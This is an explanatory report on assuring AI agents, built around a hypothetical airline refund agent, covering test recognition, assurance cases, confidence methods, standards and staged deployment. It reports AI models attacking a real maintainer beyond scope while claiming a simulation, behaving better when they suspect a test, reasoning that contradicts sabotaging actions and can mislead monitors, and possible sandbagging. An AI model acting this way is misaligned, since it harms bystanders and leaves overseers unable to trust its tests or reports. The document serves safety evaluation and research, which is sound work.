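An agent's recognising a test is a much bigger problem for claims about its conduct than for claims about its ability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it will do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. Recognising a test doesn't enable an agent to calculate a difficult refund, so a high score earned without cheating still demonstrates skill. But the agent could take more care in a test than in ordinary work, and it could certainly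 refrain from something it would otherwise do.

Developers have reported since at least 2025 that models can recognize when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that year, was far better at this than earlier models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

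Recognizing a test can distort a model's results in either direction. The model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested, which makes it look too safe. It may also behave worse, and look too dangerous, because it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues had to deal with both effects.

In the real incident, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, while stating that the maintainer was simulated. To test whether better information would have stopped it, the researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person on the real internet, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such additions, it went on with the attack in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction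 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

When asked directly and given enough of the added facts, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, then attacked anyway when the task resumed. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently did the same. The airline therefore can't find out what its agent will do by asking it about the refund policy.

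The exception was Opus 5.5, which never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more signs that it suspected a test. In the 100 simulated exercises, Anthropic's newer models likewise misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 and recognised the purpose of the test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers and users intend. The results could mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at noticing when to behave well.

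GPT-6 Astra raised the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so some of its attacks might not have happened on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The Mythos 5 incident is a good argument for this advice, because that model used the same excuse when its target was real.

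Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that its commercial products have safeguards the tests lacked. These differences are a reasonable argument against applying the 60% figure to a different kind of work, such as a refund desk, but they don't settle how much of the newer models' good behaviour depends on recognising a test.

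### Why more of the same tests cannot help

Suppose an agent recognises a share *r* of its tests and never fails on those. On the other tests, and in real use, it fails at a rate *q*. Then

failure rate in tests = (1 − *r*) × *q*.

If a test run with no failures puts an upper limit of *L* on the failure rate in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate in real use is *L*/(1 − *r*). The table applies this formula to the airline's 2,995 requests.

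| Share of tests the agent recognises | Limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| All | No limit |

If the airline knew that *r* was 90%, it could compensate by running ten times as many tests. In practice, *r* is hard to measure. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated exercises. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45%. Using 2% for *r* would barely change the limit, while using 45% would almost double it. Neither figure is clearly right, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and asking about a task's purpose may prompt a suspicion that wasn't there before.

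If the agent might recognise every test, no amount of testing can show that it will behave well in use. An agent that behaves well only in tests would produce the same perfect record as one that never fails, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose the airline starts out 90% sure that the agent is sound and thinks there is a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. After a million clean tests, the airline should still be 90% sure. To change that, it needs evidence that one kind of agent would be more likely to produce than the other.

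### Evidence that does not depend on the agent being fooled

One option is for the airline to hide test requests with known correct outcomes in the live queue, so that the agent cannot recognise them as tests. The airline could check how well they are hidden by training a separate program to tell them from real requests. If that program does no better than guessing, with an AUROC near 0.5, the agent probably can't reliably tell them apart either. Knowing the correct outcomes in advance also reduces the need for a judge.

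This works well for wrong refunds, which the airline can reverse, but badly for rare and serious misconduct, because nobody wants to give an agent a real opportunity to do grave harm. Testers have to simulate these situations, and a simulation is harder to disguise. Järviniemi and colleagues made their replication more realistic by starting from the record of an actual incident, but GPT-6 Astra still recognised the simulation so often that they excluded the model from that part of the study.

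Data from actual use come from the right mix of requests, and no test has to be disguised as real use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main basis for controlling advanced models. It would put more weight on releasing them in stages, watching live data, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. The airline might start with a small share of requests and have staff redo a random sample of the finished ones.

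Live use, unlike a test, has no answer key, and any harm is real. The quality of the data also depends on how people collect them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the collection can't yield a failure rate. It is more useful as a guide to what tests should cover. The most common category was overeagerness, at 43% of reports, while cheating to satisfy a check accounted for 6%.

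Even real use is an imperfect comparison, because some models state that they are in a simulation while doing real work, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. If a model acts recklessly because it believes this, live data would at least reveal the problem. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might stop behaving well once the suspicion fades.

Studying the inside of a model could address this more directly. Written reasoning is the easiest place to look, but it doesn't always match what the model does. UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun sabotaging a task. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with its actions, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. Faulty reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar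 incident there, because the model's mistaken belief that its targets were simulated would have seemed to justify its actions.

It may be harder for a model to misreport its activations. Researchers could look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and run the test again. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good results depended at least partly on recognising the test. If nothing changed, the researchers could conclude less, because they might have suppressed the wrong pattern. Suppression could also damage the model in other ways, so they would need to check that it still did unrelated work normally. An airline that rents a closed model can't run this experiment itself, but it can ask the supplier for the results.

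## Assurance cases: combining evidence into a justified claim

A clean test run supports a claim about the refund agent only if several premises hold, and each premise needs its own evidence. That evidence comes from the agent's access settings, from monitoring and from the record of real use. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the requirement is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The rail, offshore oil and car industries have since adopted the practice.

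### A small case for the refund agent

The top claim of an assurance case has to be exact enough for someone to prove it false. "The agent is reliable" is too vague. The airline could write instead:

*From January to March, on refund requests for tickets that customers bought directly from the airline, the agent will reach the wrong outcome on fewer than one request in 1,000.*

This claim specifies a setting, a failure, a rate and a period. The airline also has to record the context that defines the claim's terms, such as which edition of the refund policy determines whether an outcome is wrong and which version of the agent is covered. If 10,000 such requests arrive each month, the claim allows at most 29 wrong outcomes.

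The airline then divides the claim into subclaims and attaches evidence to each. The right-hand column gives a defeater for each subclaim, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Tests: on last year's mix of requests, the agent fails less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 requests, drawn at random from the log, without a failure | The agent may recognise tests and take more care in them |
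| Access limits: the agent meets only the kinds of request, and uses only the tools, that the test covered | Routing rules, permission settings and staff attempts to get round them | Agency tickets slip past the routing rule when customers mistype a booking reference |
| Monitoring: staff will notice within a week if the failure rate triples | Weekly rechecks, and a record of how many planted errors the checkers caught | The checkers may catch crude planted errors and miss subtle ones |
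| Incident record: real use has exposed no kind of failure that the tests left out | Complaints and corrections from a six-week trial | Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up without complaining |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which only remove a reason to think it true. The agency tickets that slip through rebut the second subclaim, so the airline has to change the routing rule or narrow the claim. The silence of refused customers undercuts the fourth subclaim, which may well be true but can't be inferred from an empty complaints log. The airline needs better evidence for it, such as a random sample of refusals that staff redo by hand.

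The top claim could still fail if all four subclaims were true. Suppose the airline changes its refund policy in February and nobody updates the agent. Staff notice within a week, as promised. But about 2,300 requests arrive in a week, so a failure rate of 1.3% during that week would use up the whole quarter's allowance. The fault is in the step from the subclaims to the top claim, and a plain list of evidence would probably have hidden it. The airline could fix it by making the agent stop automatically whenever the policy changes.

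### Assurance 2.0

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a strict version of the method. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they say the argument should work like a logical proof, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, they hold that the step is either a mistake or missing a subclaim. Each step also has a side-claim stating why the step is valid. In the refund case, the side-claim would be that the four subclaims cover every way of exceeding the limit, and the February policy change defeats it.

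Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The first establishes a claim about what was measured, such as "the agent passed all 2,995 tests". The second uses it to support a more useful claim, such as "the agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests". This second step depends on a side-claim that the four premises behind any test record hold, including that the tests were randomly sampled and that the agent behaves the same way outside them.

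To weigh a piece of evidence *E* for a claim *C*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One such measure is

log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ].

An agent that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 97% chance of completing 2,995 requests without a failure, while one that fails just over once in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The ratio of these chances is about 19, so a clean run is fairly strong evidence for the lower failure rate. But the run can't distinguish a reliable agent from one that behaves well only in tests, because both are equally likely to produce it. For that comparison the ratio is 1, and its logarithm, the weight of the evidence, is 0.

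The standard for the finished argument is that it must be *indefeasible*. Its developers must have considered and answered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. As soon as someone attaches a defeater to any part of the case, the argument no longer counts as sound. There are three ways forward:

- The developers investigate and find that the defeater is right. They then have to change the system or the argument.
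- They refute it with an argument or evidence of their own, and keep the exchange on file for the next person who has the same doubt.
- They accept it as a residual doubt, which they may do only if the remaining risk is negligible.

The airline could try to refute the defeater about test recognition by hiding tests in the live queue. If it can't refute the defeater, it has no sound case for its top claim, however long the testing lasted. Many organisations would find this rule uncomfortable, but it is clearer than listing the same doubt under "limitations" in a long report.

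The standard has two weaknesses when the system is an AI agent. Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote mainly about conventional software such as flight controls, say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an airline would do better to base as much of the argument as it can on parts that engineers do understand, such as a small payment program that blocks any refund above the fare. The other weakness is that the case gives no sign of a defeater nobody thought of. Developers tend to look for confirmation of their own work, so the search for defeaters needs people who want to find faults.

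In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, a sound case also supplies the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference combines with a failure-free run. Operating data cannot supply this prior.

### Putting a number on the argument

An argument is either logically sound or not, but a manager deciding whether to pay for another month of testing also wants to know how much confidence the extra testing would add.

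If a claim needs all of its subclaims, and they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. A more cautious method, which doesn't require independence, subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. With four subclaims at 95% each, the first method gives 81% and the second gives 80%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, yet 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 independent components would need about 99.95% in each. Few experts could distinguish that from 99.5%, which would leave only 61% confidence overall.

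Both methods also have the problem that each component can only lower the result, so the airline could raise its score by removing the monitoring branch. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this oddity themselves, and in 2025 they stopped recommending the two methods for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets out a replacement in which the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims address the same worry in different ways, as testing and code analysis might, confidence can rise from one level to the next. If they cover separate parts of the problem, the method takes a weighted average. It still uses the old product for a few kinds of step.

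Other researchers have borrowed from three theories of evidence, which can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose two reviewers independently examine whether the agent's access limits work. Each puts 0.6 on yes and 0.2 on no, and leaves 0.2 undecided.

- **Bayesian methods** give the claim a single probability. If each report alone would raise the probability from 50% to 70%, the two together raise it to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%.
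- **Dempster–Shafer theory** keeps the undecided share separate and produces a range. The lower end, called belief, is the share that supports the claim. The upper end, called plausibility, is everything that doesn't count against it. To combine two reports, Dempster's rule multiplies their shares, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest.
- **Subjective logic** converts each report into counts. With the usual prior weight of 2, each is worth six good outcomes and two bad ones, and cumulative fusion adds them to make twelve and four.

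| Method | One report | Two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Subjective logic | 0.70, with uncertainty 0.20 | 0.72, with uncertainty 0.11 |

The Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer calculations treat the reviewers as two witnesses to one fact, so their agreement makes the fact more credible. Cumulative fusion treats their reports as two samples from a process that succeeds about three times in four, so the second report confirms that proportion without raising it. This approach makes sense for estimating a failure rate but is odd for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the access limits work.

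Each approach has difficulties inside a larger argument. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they influence one another, can show that both reviewers relied on the same checklist, but somebody has to supply those probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many rivals to Dempster's rule as a sign that researchers have not settled how to combine evidence. For subjective logic, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) attaches two opinions to every step, one for how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and one for how credible it is if the premise is false. Doubts about the reasoning and about the evidence then both lower the resulting confidence, but the assessor has many more opinions to justify.

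### The criticism by Graydon and Holloway

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, doubted that any of these techniques was ready for use. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they looked for cases in which each of twelve techniques gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine. Where possible, they created these cases by making only small changes to the inventors' own examples, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the techniques.

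In one example, the safety of a system depended on a complete list of hazards. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, a Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. In another example, a technique averaged the confidence in two subclaims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Dividing the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Averaging can also hide one very weak subclaim among nineteen strong ones.

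Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach these calculations, because they check the logic first and nobody could judge a hazard list sound with 0.01% confidence in it. If someone did the calculation anyway, their method would multiply by the confidence in the list and give 0.009%, which is the sort of answer one would expect. They call the ten-part example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign.

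The reply works for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose assessors have 99% confidence in nineteen subclaims and 80% in a twentieth, that the agent cannot reach other customers' records. They might well let the twentieth through the logical check. The average confidence is 98%, but the probability that all twenty subclaims are true is at most 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their method is not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and suggest the older product and sum of doubts as extra warning signs.

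Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint was that the inventors had hardly tested their techniques. Only two of the twelve had any empirical support. For one, it was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral. For the other, it was an experiment with 31 master's students that used the same data to tune the technique and to judge it. A better formula does not resolve this complaint, and nobody has yet shown that people who use these numbers make better decisions about releasing a system.

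The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, since Bloomfield and Rushby also don't want anyone to release a system because of a number. They use numbers to compare arguments and to find weak spots. They show that words can mislead with the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. They show that numbers can too with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. The airline can probably use such a calculation most safely by varying one input at a time to see which doubts change the result most.

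### What the standards require

Standards bodies already expect assurance cases for self-driving vehicles. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of the American safety organisation's standard UL 4600, requires a safety case built from claims and provides long lists of prompts about what the case should consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies, that the case should continue throughout the system's life, and that both the developer and independent assessors check conformity.

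A case can meet the standard and still be inadequate. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and developers are expected to add to its lists. Outsiders may also be unable to judge the case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers need not publish any of its technical content, and an assessment report states how far the product conforms without revealing the argument.

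*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), a specification from the international standards body ISO, describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk". It applies to vehicles in series production, except mopeds, and focuses on machine learning. Its table of contents includes a chapter on assurance arguments, with sections on categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluating the argument. A later chapter covers vehicles in use, including continual, periodic re-evaluation of the argument and re-approval after retraining. ISO already lists the document for revision.

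Neither document was written for refund agents, but an airline could borrow their main idea of keeping the assurance case up to date for as long as the agent is in use.

### Updating a case while the system runs

UL 4600 connects the case to live data through safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim, so crossing the threshold is evidence against that claim. Leading indicators give early warning, while lagging ones record harm that has already happened. For the refund agent, a rise in low-confidence decisions would be a leading indicator, and the number of refunds staff had to reverse would be a lagging one.

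Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such indicators to change the confidence in a claim automatically. Their example, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a hit rate of 95.66%. With a prior weight of 2, the usual rule for turning counts into a subjective opinion gives

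*b* = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558, *d* = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434, *u* = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008.

This opinion has almost no uncertainty, although the test images might not represent real roadworks well. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty to account for doubts about the data. Moving a tenth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty would give (0.860, 0.039, 0.101), which under the same rule is equivalent to only about 18 observations instead of 2,440.

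The number is also a hit rate, not the probability that a claim is true. The test makes it almost certain that the detector finds more than 90% but less than 99% of cones like those in the test. Yet the opinion is the same whether the safety case requires 90% or 99%.

While the car drives, the method works as follows:

1. For each video frame, a monitor calculates what share of the cones within a set distance the detector missed. A share of half or more is a violation.
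2. The monitor groups the frames in tens and turns each group's clean and violating frames into an opinion.
3. It adds this evidence to the opinion on the claim by cumulative fusion.
4. If the group contained violations, it also moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the group's own disbelief.

The table starts from a belief of 0.860 and assumes that the share moved in the last step equals the group's disbelief. The middle column stops after the third step, which is the ordinary Bayesian update.

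| Ten frames with | Belief after Bayesian update | Belief after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| One violation | 0.874 | 0.801 |
| Three violations | 0.807 | 0.605 |

The row with one violation shows why Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating. Under the Bayesian update, nine clean frames out of ten raise the belief, even though the detector missed at least half the cones in the other frame. The penalty lowers the belief immediately. It also slows recovery. After three violations, belief needs six clean groups to return to 0.860, compared with two under the Bayesian update.

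Because the method counts each violation twice, as evidence and then as a refutation, its output is no longer a probability estimate and works better as an alarm level. The penalty also does not depend on how much evidence the claim already had. Without the added uncertainty, three violations would cut belief from 0.956 to 0.716, and recovery would take about 1,300 clean groups, because the large test record would then slow any change in belief. How long the alarm lasts therefore depends largely on how much uncertainty engineers add by judgement.

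Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because its view was blocked, and belief in the claim dropped before slowly recovering. Uncertainty turned into disbelief during a drive with repeated violations and into belief during a drive with none. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it produced too little evidence.

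These runs show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that it gives useful warnings on a real road. The simulator provides the true position of every cone, which a real car doesn't have. The method treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they often show nearly the same scene. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an hour on an empty motorway would raise confidence in cone detection. An airline could make the same mistake by counting unchecked refunds as correct.

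### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have also begun to write safety cases. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

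For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument with Assurance 2.0. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and setting out its structure clearly. But DeepMind did not state how confident it was in the top claim. It listed several defeaters and said the case would still hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

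The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks these abilities in actual use. The second grade was lower partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers considered calculating numerical weights but did not report them in their main findings, because the inputs were too subjective and the evidence overlapped.

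They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The damage from the CrowdStrike update meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight's loss does not. Both were accidents that nobody had to hide, so they do not show that someone could do the same on purpose without getting caught. But they cast doubt on the premise by showing that one change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

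The review has limits. Bloomfield helped invent the method that the team applied, and the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. Rushby notes that DeepMind's case follows no specific method, so some of the complaints about its form apply rules that DeepMind never adopted. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. The complaints about missing information matter more. The case does not define severe harm or specify which staff would use the model and for what, so nobody can tell what the top claim covers.

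*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops an assurance case for a company called RobotCorp, but describes the case as too immature for an assessment of confidence or residual doubt. The evidence for its new branches, on controlling the AI, did not yet exist.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think most frontier safety cases start too late. The usual argument in these cases is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

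The comparison with engines is imperfect because engineers can explain why a turbine blade will hold, but nobody can yet work out from a language model's training how it will behave in a new situation. A record of careful training would therefore be weaker evidence than a record of careful engine design. Starting the assurance case early would still help, because a developer who finds a defeater before training can change the model, the tools it will have or the plan for using it. After training, the easiest thing to change is usually the wording of the claim.

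## Deciding how far to rely on a system

Even with a sound assurance case for the refund agent, someone at the airline has to decide which refunds the agent may pay without a clerk's approval. The decision depends on how often the agent fails and how much errors and checks cost.

### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Misuse means relying on automation beyond its capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

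Trust can be right on average and still lead to both errors. A clerk who trusts the steady refund agent moderately with every refund will recheck direct tickets for no benefit and let some wrong agency refunds through. Lee and See would say this clerk's trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the system's functions. They also describe poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

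Lee and See note that operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

### Showing people a confidence figure

Displaying a system's confidence can make people's trust in it more appropriate without making their decisions more accurate. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this by having people predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. Participants followed the model more when it displayed high confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers' explanation was that people can correct a model only if they have knowledge it lacks. At the airline, a low confidence figure is useful if the clerk who receives the case can look up the fare rules, but it does little good if the clerk finds the same cases hard.

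*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed that estimates both a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness. The trust estimate depends mainly on whether the person accepts each answer, and less on ratings. The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, and changes when an observer records good or bad evidence. The testbed displays a warning if the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, which is between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task. The observer may also prompt the chatbot to correct or explain itself.

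Fifteen people used the testbed for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The observers introduced flaws into some of the answers without telling the participants. A participant's estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. A standard warning to verify the output carefully, shown on its own, did not change estimated trust on 21 of the 26 steps where the testbed had detected overtrust.

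Everyone in the study saw the trust figures, so the study didn't test whether displaying them improves decisions. It does show that the gap between a person's trust and the system's score can be misleading. All 15 sessions began with a verdict of "under-trust" because the participants' starting estimates, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, were below the benchmark score. That score measured general knowledge rather than skill at the task, so the participants may have been right to be cautious. In all six cases of overtrust, correcting an answer narrowed the gap by raising the system's score. The person's trust also rose in three of those cases.

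### When to skip the check

Selective action, in which an agent acts only above a confidence threshold, requires someone to choose the threshold. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being right, a wrong action costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and catches every error. Acting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. The airline should therefore skip the check when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

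The table assumes a check costs $2. Its last column uses the 3/*p* rule to show how many consecutive successes the airline would need, among actions rated above the threshold, to be 95% confident that errors are rare enough.

| Cost of an error | Act without a check above | Successes needed to support this |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 96% | About 75 |
| $5,000 | 99.96% | About 7,500 |
| $5 million | 99.99996% | About 7.5 million |

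Human and automated checks both miss errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on the company's coding agent, which used to ask users to approve most actions. The 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the human decisions would have stopped only six more. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the decline during a session fits the familiar problem of supervisors who stop reading approval requests.

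If a check catches only a share *s* of errors, it prevents an expected loss of *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*s* × *L*). With *s* at 13.6%, the threshold for a $50 refund falls from 96% to about 71%. The threshold falls because the check catches too few errors to be worth its $2 price above that level, and the agent is no safer than before. For a $5,000 payment at 99% confidence, the same check is worth buying because it prevents $6.80 of expected loss, but $43.20 remains. The airline then needs a better check, or should not let the agent make the payment.

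The rule fails more directly when the agent's confidence is badly calibrated. If the agent reports 97% confidence on $50 refunds, the airline expects to lose an average of $1.50 on each and skips the $2 check. But if the agent gets only 90% of them right, the average loss is $5. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that automatically blocks code changes when a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. When the agent reports 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time, so the policy blocks dozens of good changes.

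The threshold is also hard to set from a small sample. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) tested a system that matches software vulnerabilities in vehicles to known methods of attack and accepts its own answer when its confidence is above 0.74. Resampling the 62 cases used for development gave a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.94 for that threshold. The exact threshold mattered less than this wide range suggests, because between 78% and 90% of accepted answers were correct throughout it, though even 90% would be too low for unchecked $50 refunds.

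The rule works for small refunds because the airline makes thousands of them and can absorb the losses. It is a poor guide when one error could kill someone or destroy the company, because later savings cannot make up for that. The size of such a loss is also usually a guess, and the table shows how quickly the required confidence exceeds what anyone can verify. At 10,000 requests a month, 7.5 million successes would take more than 60 years. The rule also applies to each action separately, whereas one misread policy could produce a thousand wrong refunds in an afternoon.

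A fixed limit is safer in these cases. The airline could cap the agent's total daily payments and require approval for anything it cannot reverse. This might not slow the work much. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Approvers would also be more likely to stay alert with so few requests.

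### Starting small

Uncertainty about a new system's safety is a reason not to allow large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove that uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe this problem for cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Developers usually respond with staged deployment, starting with a few vehicles or requests and expanding if nothing goes wrong.

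Assessments made before use can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Strigini (2025) shows that even a little doubt can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails on one mission in ten million, but allow a 10% chance that it fails on one in a hundred. The overall chance of failure on the next mission is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to the doubt. If those were the only two possibilities, 300 missions without failure would cut the chance to about one in 18,000.

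Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a staged deployment can grow. They call the process confidence bootstrapping: limited confidence permits limited use, and safe use then supports more. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor states only a prior confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past operation without a mishap, then the chance of getting through *k* times as much again is at least the smallest value, over all possible *x*, of

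[*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*].

The table gives the prior confidence needed for 95% confidence that the next stage will be free of mishaps.

| Length of next stage, relative to all past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| Half | 72% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Twice | 88% |
| Five times | 92% |
| A hundred times | 95% |

The airline could apply this to the small payment program that blocks refunds above the fare. Suppose engineers are 92% confident that the program has no fault that would let an overpayment through. After 1,000 requests without an overpayment, the airline can be 95% confident that the next 5,000 will have none. After all 6,000 without an overpayment, it can be 95% confident about the next 30,000. For the first 1,000 requests, the airline has only the engineers' 92% confidence to rely on, so it should choose requests where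 an overpayment would be small and easy to recover.

Growth uses up this allowance faster. With a fixed number of vehicles and the same 92%, one year of safe driving supports five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from zero, one year supports only about a year and five months more, because more vehicles share the permitted mileage. Five years of such growth supports another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the maker then doubles production. A company can limit its risk by controlling how fast it expands.

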